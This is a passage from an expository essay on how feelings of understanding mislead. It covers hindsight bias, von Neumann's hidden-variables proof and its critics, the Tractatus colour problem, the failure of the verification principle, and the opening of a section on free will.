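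Ylikoski thinks of understanding as an ability rather than an experience. A person who understands something can say what would happen if things were different, and the feeling of understanding is only a fallible sign of this ability. On this view, people can test their understanding by trying to use it. Yudkowsky's demand for a step-by-step account of an intuition is such a test, and it is harder to pass than the test of asking oneself whether any question remains.

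But such a test mainly shows how complete an explanation is, not whether it is true. An astrologer may explain in detail how the position of Saturn shapes a person's character, and answer every question about what would change if Saturn were elsewhere. Rozenblit and Keil could compare their participants with experts who knew how the devices worked, but no such experts exist for an open conceptual problem.

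The cause of the drop is also unclear. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also lower their ratings after explaining something unrelated, so part of the drop may come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap. The exercise is still a useful warning, but a lower rating does not necessarily mean that someone has found what is wrong with the explanation.

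### Knowing how things turned out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how easily people can come to see an outcome as foreseeable. In one experiment, participants read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group wasn't told how the war ended, while each of four other groups read a different ending, presented as fact. Participants then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

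| Outcome | Average probability when told no ending | Average probability when told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each group that read an ending found it more likely than the uninformed group did, although at most one ending could be true. The ending people read also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. This is a laboratory version of the earlier example of five schools that each find their own answer obvious. Because the increase was similar for true and false endings, the sense that an outcome was foreseeable was almost no evidence that it had happened.

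People were largely unaware that knowing the ending had changed their judgment. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and in a third, to predict the answers of others who did not know it. In both cases, they overestimated how foreseeable the reported ending had been, so a person cannot remove the bias simply by deciding to ignore what they have learned.

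Later work supports Fischhoff's findings. In 2004, Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect size of 0.39. Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with nearly 900 people and found the bias again.

Scientific results can look inevitable once people know them. In a 1977 study, Slovic and Fischhoff described experiments to people, told some of them how the first trial had turned out, and asked the others to imagine that outcome. Those who were told the outcome were more confident that further trials would repeat it. The difference shrank, but did not disappear, when participants had to consider how the research could have turned out differently.

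These experiments concerned events and measurements, so applying them to conceptual answers is an extrapolation. Still, a reader who learns that experts have accepted an answer has a result to explain, and can start to see earlier work as leading up to it. Soares remarks that good results usually sound obvious once stated. If the bias works the same way for conceptual answers, many bad results would too. Slovic and Fischhoff's exercise suggests that readers could partly correct for this by trying to describe how a rival answer could have come to seem just as natural.

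### Scientists and partial understanding

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, who had little at stake. Scientists have training and colleagues who criticise their work, but Ylikoski doubts that this protects them from the illusion of explanatory depth. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods, but authors usually put their explanations in the discussion section, where editors often accept vague ones. Scientists also cannot look up the correct explanation of something that nobody has explained yet. And they must rely on specialists in other fields whose understanding they are not competent to judge. Ylikoski offers these points as hypotheses and does not measure how often scientists are wrong about their own understanding. His argument does not depend on Trout's claim that people are generally overconfident.

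In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) make a bolder claim than Keil's earlier one, that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. Mathematical and computer models make this worse, they argue, because their precision and often good predictions can give scientists the false impression that they have found the causes. Their main example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Most scientists use it and believe they understand it, but according to the essay even this simple method is hard to understand deeply.

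Kenny Yu and two colleagues agree that scientists can overestimate their understanding, but object that the essay also counts partial understanding as an illusion. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why they have that shape. Kepler's account was incomplete, but it was a real discovery and gave Newton something definite to explain. Yu's group argues that scientists who know the limits of their understanding are not under an illusion. If every gap in causal knowledge counted as an illusion, all of science would be illusory forever, including Newtonian mechanics, which still works within its domain.

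*Scientific Misunderstanding* argues that the essay never specifies its central notion well enough and supports it with unsuitable examples. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* objects that the essay mistakes the limits of individuals for failures of science as a whole. A scientist may overestimate their own understanding while rivals find the mistake, if the rivals have some way to find it. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* accepts that scientists have illusions of understanding but argues that no theory can do without them. It holds that these illusions cause trouble only when scientists become complacent and stop trying to improve their understanding.

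Yu's distinction is a good one, and it narrows the charge to people who do not notice what they are missing. But it does little to defend someone who says a conceptual problem is solved and no question remains. They do not claim partial understanding, so if the answer has a serious gap, they have overlooked it. Unlike Kepler, who could be confident about the shape of the orbits while leaving their cause open, a philosopher who declares that the whole question of free will has gone away leaves no part of it open.

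Neither side of this debate has counted how often scientists overlook such gaps. Laboratory rates can't be used as an estimate, because they depend on which puzzles the experimenters chose. Measuring how often the feeling misleads researchers would require tracing what later happened to answers they accepted as final.

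## Von Neumann's proof that quantum mechanics cannot be completed

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles, usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. Two atoms prepared in exactly the same way can give different results, and nothing in the theory explains the difference. Perhaps the atoms differed from the start in some way that the theory leaves out. Physicists call such a missing property a hidden variable if knowing it, along with the quantum description, would let them predict every result with certainty. In 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to show that hidden variables are impossible. Few specialists now think it showed this, but there is still disagreement about whether von Neumann made a mistake.

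Physicists had already used hidden variables successfully when they explained the pressure of a gas by the motion of molecules too small to see. Von Neumann mentioned this success himself, as Dieks (2018) notes in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*. But more measurements alone would not settle whether hidden variables could also underlie quantum mechanics, because their advocates wanted to explain the theory's predictions without changing them. A mathematical proof therefore seemed to be the right way to settle the question.

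### What the proof assumes

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out von Neumann's four assumptions. Two of them link physical quantities, such as energy or momentum, to the mathematical objects that represent them in quantum mechanics, called operators. Each quantity has exactly one operator, and if two quantities have the operators R and S, their sum has the operator R + S. The other two assumptions concern averages over an ensemble, which is a large collection of systems prepared in the same way. Every quantity has an average, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

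average(R + S) = average(R) + average(S)

This last rule is trivial in everyday life. If families spend an average of $900 a month on rent and $600 on food, they spend an average of $1,500 on both, because each family's total is its rent plus its food bill. But von Neumann also applied the rule to quantities that nobody can measure together. In quantum mechanics, an experimenter cannot precisely measure both a particle's position and its momentum at the same time, so there may be no pair of results to add up.

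From these assumptions, von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages, then used it to rule out hidden variables. If hidden variables existed, one could in principle sort an ensemble into groups in which the result of every measurement was certain, so the probability of a "yes" to any yes-or-no question about a particle would be either 0 or 1. But under the formula, this probability can change only smoothly as one question gradually turns into another, for example as an experimenter tilts a magnet. Since it could not jump between 0 and 1, it would have to stay the same. Every question would then have the same answer, including "Does it point up?" and "Does it point down?", which is impossible.

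The mathematics is valid, and even the proof's harshest critics accept this. They object to the rule about averages.

### Why individual values cannot add up

The simplest example uses spin, a property that makes some particles behave like tiny magnets. An experimenter measures the spin along a direction by sending the particle through a magnet oriented that way, and the result is always +1 or −1 in suitable units. Measuring spin along two perpendicular directions, x and y, requires two different magnet orientations, so nobody can do both at once.

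The spin along the diagonal halfway between x and y is also always +1 or −1, and its operator is the sum of the x and y operators divided by √2. Suppose each particle carried definite values for x and y, and its diagonal value were their sum divided by √2. The possible sums are −2, 0 and 2, so the diagonal value would be 0 or about ±1.41, never ±1. Mermin (1993) uses this example in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* to show that hidden values cannot add this way in each particle and still agree with experiment.

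The averages do add up, however. For particles prepared with a spin of +1 along x, quantum mechanics gives an average of 1 along x, 0 along y and about 0.71 along the diagonal. Multiplying the diagonal average by √2 gives 1, which is the sum of the other two. So the rule holds for the whole ensemble, but it is unclear why it should also hold within each group that hidden variables would pick out.

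### An objection that hardly anyone noticed

The German philosopher Grete Hermann raised this question in an essay published in 1935. In Mermin and Schack's translation, she wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with the rule about averages. Hermann accepted the rule for ensembles described by an ordinary quantum state, because it follows from the theory. But nobody had shown that it also held for smaller groups selected by some new feature. She concluded that the argument was circular, because applying the rule to these groups assumed that no such feature could affect the results, which was what von Neumann had set out to prove.

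Hermann's criticism had almost no effect. *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944-45 debate* (2026) quotes the suggestion that this was partly because she was "young, a woman and an outsider". Dieks adds that Bohr, Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read an earlier version and took it seriously. Weizsäcker conceded in a letter that mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables, but thought there were strong physical reasons against them. After long discussions with Heisenberg, Hermann came to agree. She published the criticism in a little-known philosophical series. In her four-page summary for a scientific journal, she did not mention von Neumann and argued that nobody needed to look for hidden variables.

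Hermann's objection was available three years after the proof, and some of the leading physicists of the time knew about it. But it was easy to regard as a technicality, because both they and Hermann accepted the proof's conclusion for other reasons.

Meanwhile, others relied on the proof. In a debate about determinism in *Nature* in 1944–45, Whittaker and Bose used it to argue against hidden variables. Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a hidden-variable theory in 1927 and then abandoned it, admitted in 1953 that he had overrated the scope of von Neumann's theorem. As late as 1963, Jauch and Piron wrote that there was "no more chance than there was thirty years ago" of introducing hidden variables. Mermin recalls that generations of graduate students who might have tried were "beaten into submission" by the claim that von Neumann had proved it could not be done. He wonders whether they or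 their teachers had ever studied the proof.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1944 that there was no compelling logical reason against a return to determinism, only a lack of evidence for it. Dieks also points out that leading physicists rarely discussed concrete hidden-variable theories before 1952, so it is hard to tell how many avoided the subject because of the proof and how many found it unpromising.

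### A theory that was supposed to be impossible

In 1952, David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics. It revived de Broglie's 1927 idea that a particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. De Broglie therefore had a rough version of the counterexample to von Neumann's proof five years before von Neumann's book appeared, though he had not worked out how measurement would fit into it.

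Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, explains how Bohm's theory escapes the theorem. Bohm considered a particle in a closed box with perfectly reflecting walls. In his theory, the particle can be at rest even when it has a lot of energy. Measuring its momentum changes the guiding wave and sets the particle moving, so the result matches the prediction of ordinary quantum mechanics. Measured values can therefore obey the quantum rules even though the underlying properties do not.

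Bohm had studied the proof closely and wrote that von Neumann had restricted himself to "an excessively narrow class of hidden parameters". By Bohm's account, von Neumann considered the new theory correct and even elegant, but expected difficulties in extending it to spin. Others disliked the theory for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Wolfgang Pauli, for example, called it a cheque that nobody could cash, because it made no new predictions.

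The physicist John Bell recalled, "in 1952 I saw the impossible done." He concluded that something must be wrong with the proof, but could not read it because nobody had yet translated the book from German. An English version came out in 1955. Bell's analysis did not appear until 1966, partly because the manuscript sat in a drawer at the journal's office for more than a year.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, conceded that the rule about averages "seems very reasonable" at first sight, but then raised essentially the same objection as Hermann, whose work he did not know. Measuring the sum of the x and y spins requires a third orientation of the magnet, so the result need not equal the sum of the results that the other two orientations would have given. Only the averages over all values of the hidden variable have to agree with quantum mechanics.

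To show that this was possible, Bell constructed a simple model in which each particle carries a hidden number between −½ and ½. The number and the quantum state together fix the result for every direction. For particles prepared with a spin of +1 along x, Bell's rule divides the ensemble into three groups:

| Share of particles | x | y | x value plus y value | Result of measuring the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
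| 15% | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 35% | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

To measure the sum, an experimenter turns the magnet to the diagonal and multiplies the result by √2. The last two columns differ in every group but have the same average. Von Neumann's rule therefore holds for the whole ensemble but fails in each group, and nothing an experimenter could see contradicts quantum mechanics. Bell used the model only to show that the proof had not excluded it, and did not suggest that real particles work this way.

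Bell then found the same kind of problem in newer proofs. Jauch and Piron had replaced the rule about averages with an axiom modelled on ordinary logic, in which "a and b" is true whenever a is true and b is true. But in their axiom, a and b stood for results of measurements that might require different apparatus. Bell also derived an impossibility proof that applied the rule about averages only to quantities that people can measure together. This seemed to avoid the objection, but the conclusion was so strong that Bell became suspicious of the "apparently innocent assumptions" behind it and checked them before any looked wrong. He found that the proof also relied on the unstated assumption that the result of measuring one quantity does not depend on which others the experimenter measures with it.

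Opinion changed slowly. Bell wrote in 1966 that awareness of the proof's limits was "far from universal". A year later, Kochen and Specker still called the whole subject controversial and obscure in *The Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*.

### Was the mistake obvious?

The criticism became harsher as it won acceptance. Bell called the rule reasonable at first sight in 1966, but in a 1988 magazine interview he said the proof was "not merely false but *foolish*". In 1993, Mermin called the assumption silly and doubted that people who cited the proof had read it. This is consistent with hindsight bias, since by then a working counterexample was widely known, although Bell may have been speaking more freely to a magazine than he would in a journal.

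Bub and Dieks argue that the critics misread von Neumann. They start from a difficulty that von Neumann himself discussed. An electron's energy in an atom is the sum of one part that depends on its momentum and another that depends on its position. Nobody can measure both parts together, so physicists find the energy from the light that the atom emits. This makes it unclear what calling the energy a "sum" means. On Bub's reading, von Neumann answers with the rule about averages, which defines the sum of two such quantities as the quantity whose average, in every ensemble, equals the sum of their averages. The rule would then be a definition, not a silly mistake about how particles behave.

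If the rule is a definition, hidden variables must conflict with one of the other assumptions, which link quantities to operators. Bub and Dieks think von Neumann's real conclusion was that a theory with hidden variables could not represent its basic properties by operators in the usual way. Bohm's theory does not represent them that way.

Dieks also cites passages in which von Neumann was more careful than his reputation suggests. In the book's introduction, von Neumann states only that hidden variables conflict with certain basic postulates of quantum mechanics, and he later concedes that it would be an exaggeration to announce the end of causality. But he went on to write that there was "no reason and no excuse to keep on talking about causality in nature". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that the search for hidden variables was over.

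Mermin and Schack reply that the proof already contains another way to define a sum, which is to add the two operators and take the quantity that corresponds to the result. For spin, turning the magnet to the diagonal measures this quantity. The rule about averages then becomes a real claim about that quantity, and it can fail in the groups picked out by hidden variables without contradicting quantum mechanics. They believe von Neumann overlooked this possibility, and they stand by the word "silly".

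The two sides disagree about which of the table's last two columns to call the sum. Bub would choose the fourth, because its average equals the sum of the averages whatever values the particles have. But then the link to operators fails, since measuring along the diagonal never gives 0 or 2. Mermin and Schack would choose the fifth, because it has the right operator, but then the rule about averages fails in each group. Either way, a hidden-variable theory must give up one of von Neumann's assumptions, and it can still make the right predictions. The dispute is mainly about which assumption von Neumann should have questioned, and how foolish he was not to question it.

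Later authors have not settled the question. Acuña (2021), in *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited*, largely sides with Bub and Dieks. He points out that von Neumann first proved the theorem in 1927 to derive the quantum formula for averages, without mentioning hidden variables, and argues that the rule was a sensible assumption for that purpose. If the diagonal spin did not obey the rule, calling it the sum of the other two would be a mere label. But Acuña thinks von Neumann made a different mistake by concluding that any hidden-variable theory would make wrong predictions. Von Neumann wrote in his book that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for such a theory to be possible. Acuña considers this wrong but not silly, because von Neumann had not foreseen a theory like Bohm's. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) takes a similar position, that the theorem is correct and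 not circular but von Neumann read too much into it.

Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, defend von Neumann more strongly and blame part of the confusion on the translation. In the German text, von Neumann says he will examine ("prüfen") whether hidden variables are possible, but the English version has "prove". The mistranslation cannot explain Hermann's objection, since she probably read the original. Bacciagaluppi (2025), in *Von Neumann, (re-)constructions and hidden variables*, reports that Hermann later withdrew the charge of circularity, but says she was right that the theorem shows only that a theory with hidden variables would need a different mathematical structure.

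Acuña's reading seems to fit the evidence best, because it accounts for both the cautious passages and the sweeping one. It also suggests why the proof was so persuasive. Von Neumann thought the success of quantum mechanics had already established the link between quantities and operators, so he had no obvious reason to doubt that a rival theory would need it too. A proof check, one of the external checks described earlier, would have found no faulty step. People reexamined the assumptions only after a different kind of check, Bohm's counterexample.

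The simpler story, in which Bell exposed an obvious blunder, still circulates. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), a paper on mathematical logic, presents von Neumann's proof as a warning about hidden assumptions and cites Dieks's summary of the standard account, which Dieks wrote in order to dispute that account. Mitsch (2022), in *Hilbert-Style Axiomatic Completion*, argues that the theorem correctly captured a feature of the quantum theory of its time, and calls this reading "obvious" once one recalls how von Neumann worked. Mitsch's reading and Bell's have each looked obvious to an expert. But whatever von Neumann meant, Bell's model shows that hidden variables are possible for a single spin, and anyone can check its arithmetic.

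## Wittgenstein's Tractatus and the verification principle

Von Neumann's readers thought his proof had settled one question in physics. Fourteen years before it appeared, the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein claimed to have solved the problems of philosophy as a whole. In the preface to his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922), a short book of numbered remarks, he called the truth of his thoughts "unassailable and definitive" and wrote that the problems "have in essentials been finally solved". The preface is dated Vienna 1918, and the book came out in German in 1921 and in English a year later. It strongly influenced the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians around Moritz Schlick. In 1930 Schlick announced that the conflict between philosophical systems was over. Wittgenstein had given up a central assumption of his book in 1929, and the Circle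 never found a satisfactory way to state the criterion on which Schlick's announcement depended.

### Why the Tractatus seemed to leave nothing over

Wittgenstein starts by asking what a sentence must be like to mean anything. He thinks of a sentence as a picture of a possible state of affairs. The simplest sentences, which he calls elementary propositions, each assert one simple fact. All other meaningful sentences combine elementary propositions using words like "and", "or" and "not", so anyone who knew which elementary propositions were true could work out whether any other meaningful sentence was true.

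A. J. Ayer, who popularised the Circle's ideas in Britain, gives an example in his introduction to the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959). We learn something from being told that lions are carnivorous, because the sentence fits some possible states of affairs and not others. The sentence "Lions either are or are not carnivorous" is uninformative because it is true whatever lions eat. Wittgenstein calls such a sentence a tautology. He holds that logic consists entirely of tautologies and that the only necessity is logical necessity, so we learn nothing about the world from a sentence that could not have been false.

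This leaves philosophers with very little to assert. Natural science contains all the true propositions, and a claim such as "everything happens for the best" does not distinguish one possible state of affairs from another. Wittgenstein concludes that most philosophical questions are senseless and that "the deepest problems are really no problems". In a letter to Bertrand Russell, quoted in Standard Ebooks' *The Book That Solved Philosophy*, he called the question of what language can express "the cardinal problem of philosophy". If he had solved that problem, he did not need to address the others individually.

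The theory of language in the Tractatus determines in advance what counts as a question. Wittgenstein says that any question one can ask has an answer, and that people see the solution to the problem of life in the vanishing of the problem. Readers who accept this will attribute whatever still bothers them to a misuse of language, so they will find no question left over. Because this would happen even if the theory were false, the absence of a lingering question, which Yudkowsky expects when someone has really dissolved a problem, is hardly any evidence for the theory.

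Wittgenstein did not offer the feeling as an argument. He writes in the same book that "obviousness is no justification for our belief" in a proposition, and finds it remarkable that a thinker as exact as the logician Gottlob Frege relied on self-evidence. He predicts that his method will leave the other person dissatisfied. He accepts that his propositions are senseless by his own standard, and compares them to a ladder that the reader should throw away after climbing it. Ayer calls this "a vain attempt to have it both ways", since a sentence that states nothing cannot state a truth. Wittgenstein had seen this difficulty and thought he could accept it, so it did less damage than the colour problem, which he thought he had solved.

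### Red and blue

The theory requires elementary propositions to be independent, so that the truth of one never settles the truth of another. If one elementary proposition could exclude another, "not both" would be necessarily true without being a tautology, and logical necessity would not be the only kind. Two elementary propositions must therefore allow all four combinations of true and false. Colours seem to allow only three:

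| This point is red | This point is blue | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | No |
| True | False | Yes |
| False | True | Yes |
| False | False | Yes |

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein infers from this case that statements about colours cannot be elementary, and that a full analysis would turn "this is both red and blue" into an explicit contradiction. To sketch how this might go, he says that in physics the contradiction appears as the impossibility of a particle having two velocities, and so being in two places, at the same time.

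Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who had helped to translate the book, reviewed it in 1923 (reprinted in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Ramsey, 1931). He objects that physics only moves the difficulty to "the necessary properties of space, time, and matter". The claim that a particle cannot be in two places at once is no more a tautology than the claim that a point cannot have two colours. Monk (2016) takes Ramsey to be suggesting that this impossibility is a feature of the world. Ramsey adds an example about time. If breakfast comes between waking and dinner, and lunch comes between breakfast and dinner, then lunch must come between waking and dinner. It is hard to see how to analyse this necessity into a tautology.

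Ramsey's editor reports that, after talking to Wittgenstein, Ramsey admitted having misunderstood the book on many points. On colours, however, Wittgenstein changed his mind. His 1929 paper *Some Remarks on Logical Form* discusses properties that come in degrees, such as brightness, temperature and pitch. He had once thought that a statement of degree listed a number of units and then added "and nothing else", as when someone lists the contents of a pocket. This would have saved the theory, because "one unit of brightness and nothing else" contradicts "two units of brightness", so the clash between two degrees would be a matter of logic.

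But the analysis fails. Let b be one unit of brightness. "It has two units" would become "it has b and it has b", which means the same as "it has b". If one instead gave the units different names, b′ and b″, a thing with only one unit would have to have either b′ or b″, and it is absurd to ask which. Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree cannot be analysed further, and that numbers must appear in the elementary propositions themselves. Such propositions do exclude one another, as when its being eighty degrees outside rules out its being ninety.

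He tried to limit the damage by distinguishing exclusion from contradiction. A contradiction has all four rows in its truth table and is false in each. For "this is red" and "this is blue", the row where both are true should be missing, just as two people cannot both occupy a chair that has room for one. Wittgenstein wanted a notation whose rules would exclude such rows. He admitted that nobody could state the rules until the analysis of colours, sounds and so on was complete, and it was not. In the *Tractatus* he had written that "there can never be surprises in logic", but now a logician had to study the phenomena to find out which combinations were possible.

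He soon lost faith in this repair too. *Kilka uwag o formie logicznej* (1997), a Polish translation, reports that he wrote the paper for a philosophy meeting but spoke there about infinity in mathematics instead, and later called the paper worthless. According to a Ukrainian edition of the paper, he abandoned the theory of elementary propositions the following year.

Ramsey needed no experiment to make his objection. The counterexample was in the book, and he only had to ask whether Wittgenstein's explanation removed the difficulty or relocated it. Even after finding this gap, Ramsey felt that philosophy was finished. In 1925, two years after publishing the objection in his review, he gave a playful talk to a Cambridge discussion society, saying that "we have really settled everything" by realising that there is nothing to know except science. In support, he cited the conclusion of Wittgenstein,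 "the greatest modern philosopher", that philosophy is an activity that merely cures headaches.

### The Vienna Circle's turning point

Schlick's essay "The Turning Point in Philosophy" (*Die Wende der Philosophie*) opened the first issue of the Circle's journal, *Erkenntnis*. In it he declared that "an end has come to the fruitless conflict of systems", though he conceded that two thousand years of experience seemed to teach people not to take such claims seriously. Descartes, Spinoza and Kant had each believed that they were putting philosophy on a new footing. Schlick described the turning point as "endgültig", which is translated as "decisive" in *Logical Positivism* but is closer to "final".

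Schlick credits Wittgenstein with reaching this point first, but gives the idea a more practical form. He argues that to know what a question means is to know what would answer it, and that this is ultimately always some observation. A question that no observation could answer is therefore only a string of words that looks like a question. The Circle summed this up in the slogan that the meaning of a proposition is its method of verification. The encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle* credits Friedrich Waismann, another member, with the first explicit formulation, in 1930.

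Rudolf Carnap, also of the Circle, illustrated the idea with an invented word. Suppose someone claims that some things are "teavy" and others are not, but that no one could ever tell which are which. The speaker may associate images and feelings with the word, but we would still say it has no meaning. Carnap thought much of the vocabulary of metaphysics was like this. The Circle treated whole debates the same way. Realists say that the things we perceive exist outside our minds, and idealists deny it, but both expect exactly the same experiences, so no observation could settle which is right. Schlick thought the problem of free will was a pseudo-problem too.

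The criterion seemed complete because a single test could dispose of any metaphysical problem, including those nobody had yet thought of. It also explained why philosophers had argued for so long without result. Schlick expected some of them to carry on for centuries, like actors who have not noticed that the audience is leaving. He also wrote that we either have the meaning of a statement or do not, and that nobody can speak of the probability that a meaning is the right one. This ruled out treating an apparently successful clarification as strong or weak evidence.

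### From a slogan to a definition

To use the slogan as a test, the positivists had to state exactly how a sentence must be related to observations. The philosopher Carl Hempel surveyed their attempts in an essay that *Logical Positivism* reprints. His stock example of a sentence that should fail is "The absolute is perfect", where "the absolute" is a metaphysician's name for ultimate reality. The first three proposals had these results:

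| A sentence is meaningful if | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| observations could prove it | "All swans are white" | "This swan is white or the absolute is perfect" |
| observations could refute it | "There is at least one unicorn" | "All swans are white and the absolute is perfect" |
| it helps to predict an observation (Ayer, 1936) | Nothing | Every sentence |

The first proposal excludes scientific laws, because no finite number of white swans proves that all swans are white. The first two proposals also count some sentences as meaningful but not their denials. Under the first, "there is a unicorn" is meaningful because observations could prove it, but "there are no unicorns" is not, because no observations could. Hempel regarded this as unacceptable, because if a sentence is true or false, its denial must be too.

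Ayer's proposal in *Language, Truth and Logic* was closer to how scientists work. They usually need other premises to derive a prediction from a theory, so Ayer required only that a sentence, together with some other premises, imply an observation that those premises did not imply alone. But he put no limits on the other premises. "The absolute is perfect" therefore passes the test if the added premise is "If the absolute is perfect, then this apple is red". Together they imply "This apple is red", which the added premise does not imply alone. Any sentence can pass in the same way.

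Ayer saw the problem himself and revised the criterion for the second edition in 1946. The new version has two levels:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails a further observation statement that does not follow from those others alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that does not follow from those premises alone. Each of the other premises must be analytic (true by virtue of meaning), directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

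A non-analytic statement is then meaningful only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable. This blocks the trick with the apple, because the conditional about the absolute does not qualify as a premise unless someone has already shown it is verifiable.

The logician Alonzo Church refuted the new version in a review that appeared on two pages of a journal, Church (1949), *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*. The argument needs three observation statements, none of which entails another. For example, let O1 be "the cup is white", O2 "the kettle is hot" and O3 "the window is open". Let S be any statement at all, such as "The absolute is perfect". Now build this sentence, D:

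(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

In words, either the cup is not white and the kettle is hot, or the window is open and the absolute is not perfect. The argument has three steps.

1. Combine D with O1. If the cup is white, the first half of D is false, so the second half must be true, and the window is open. D and O1 together therefore entail O3, which O1 alone does not. So D is directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
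2. Combine D with S. If S is true, the second half of D is false, so the first half must be true, and the kettle is hot. S and D together therefore entail O2. If D alone does not entail O2, then S is indirectly verifiable.
3. Suppose instead that D alone does entail O2. Then each half of D must entail it, including the second half, "O3 and not-S". So not-S together with O3 entails O2, which O3 alone does not. In that case, not-S is directly verifiable.

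So either S or its denial meets the criterion, whatever the content of S. Since a sentence is meaningful if its denial is, the criterion excludes no sentence that can be true or false.

Hempel objected more simply that if S passes, so does "S and the absolute is perfect", because whatever follows from S also follows from the longer sentence. He concluded that it was "useless to continue the search" for a criterion based on deducing observations from single sentences, since the result would always be too strict, too lenient or both. He suggested designing an artificial language that excludes sentences like "The absolute is perfect", and calling a sentence meaningful if it can be translated into that language. But which sentences count as meaningful then depends on the vocabulary and grammar the designer chooses, and a metaphysician can reject that choice.

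As with the colour problem, the decisive check was a counterexample found by reasoning. Church could find it because Ayer's definition was exact enough for others to derive its consequences. Schlick's essay contains no definition that exact. Ayer recalled in 1959 that the positivists had used the principle without waiting for a proper formulation, because they considered its general purport "sufficiently clear". They discovered the gaps when they had to spell the idea out, as did the people who rated their understanding of household devices before trying to explain them.

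Ayer wrote in 1959 that the attempts to make the principle precise had not been "altogether satisfactory". Critics had long objected that the principle is neither a truth of logic nor something that observation could verify. Ayer replied that the Circle had in effect adopted it as a convention about what to call meaningful. But a convention cannot show that metaphysicians are talking nonsense. He wrote that the most anyone had proved was that metaphysicians' statements differ in kind from those of logic, science and common sense. In his words, it "does not follow unless one makes it follow" that these statements are neither true nor false.

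Ayer still valued the convention for discouraging people from treating metaphysicians as scientists with access to a deeper layer of facts, but he thought it could keep people from seeing what was interesting in metaphysics. For example, J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal. Ayer considered the argument invalid, but thought that people could understand time better by working out how to answer it. The Vienna Circle had hoped to set philosophy on the sure path of a science, but Ayer wrote that it had not done so and that this might be impossible.

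### What the counterexamples left standing

Church refuted a definition, but he didn't show that "The absolute is perfect" means something, and "teavy" is still a meaningless word. Likewise, the colour problem shows that simple statements about colour are not independent of one another, but philosophers may still be right that some of their questions come from misunderstanding language.

In section 133 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein still aims at "complete clarity", which he says means that the philosophical problems should disappear completely. But he no longer claims that one theory of language makes them all disappear together. He describes a variety of methods, which he compares to different therapies, and says that the real discovery is the one that lets him stop doing philosophy when he wants to. Philosophers in Britain took up this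 approach. Ayer describes how they came to treat the metaphysician as a patient instead of a criminal, and to examine particular examples closely instead of applying a general test.

Defenders of dissolution can therefore say that the method survived the doctrine's failure. They have a good case, since a philosopher can clear up a particular confusion about time without a general theory of meaning, just as people can correct a bad argument without a complete theory of logic. The objections of Ramsey and Church do not affect such work. But the work is harder to check than Ayer's criterion, which a single construction was enough to refute because it applied to every sentence. A philosopher who treats one confusion at a time makes no general claim that a counterexample could overturn.

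## The free will problem and its rival dissolutions

Free will was on Schlick's list of pseudo-problems, and philosophers have probably declared no other problem dissolved so often. It starts from determinism, which is roughly the claim that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. Suppose Ann sits through a vote without raising her hand. If determinism is true, the state of the world before her birth, together with the laws, already settled that she would not raise it. Yet we ordinarily believe that she could have, and we may blame her because she didn't. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, sets out the conflict in four steps:

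1. If determinism is true, events before a person's birth causally necessitate everything that person does.
2. If so, nobody could ever have acted otherwise.
3. People have free will only if they could at least sometimes have acted otherwise.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody has free will.

Incompatibilists accept this conclusion and compatibilists reject it. Physicists cannot settle the dispute by finding out whether our world is deterministic, because the two sides disagree about whether free will could exist in any deterministic world.

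### Freedom as the absence of compulsion

The classic dissolution, which goes back to David Hume, contrasts freedom with compulsion rather than with causation. A prisoner in chains is unfree because the chains stop him from doing what he wants, not because his actions have causes. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, describes how Schlick developed this idea. Schlick thought philosophers had confused two kinds of law. A government's laws compel people who want to do something else, but laws of nature only describe what always happens, so they cannot force anyone to act against their wishes. On this view, the only question left is whether we can act on our desires, and the obvious answer is that we sometimes can.

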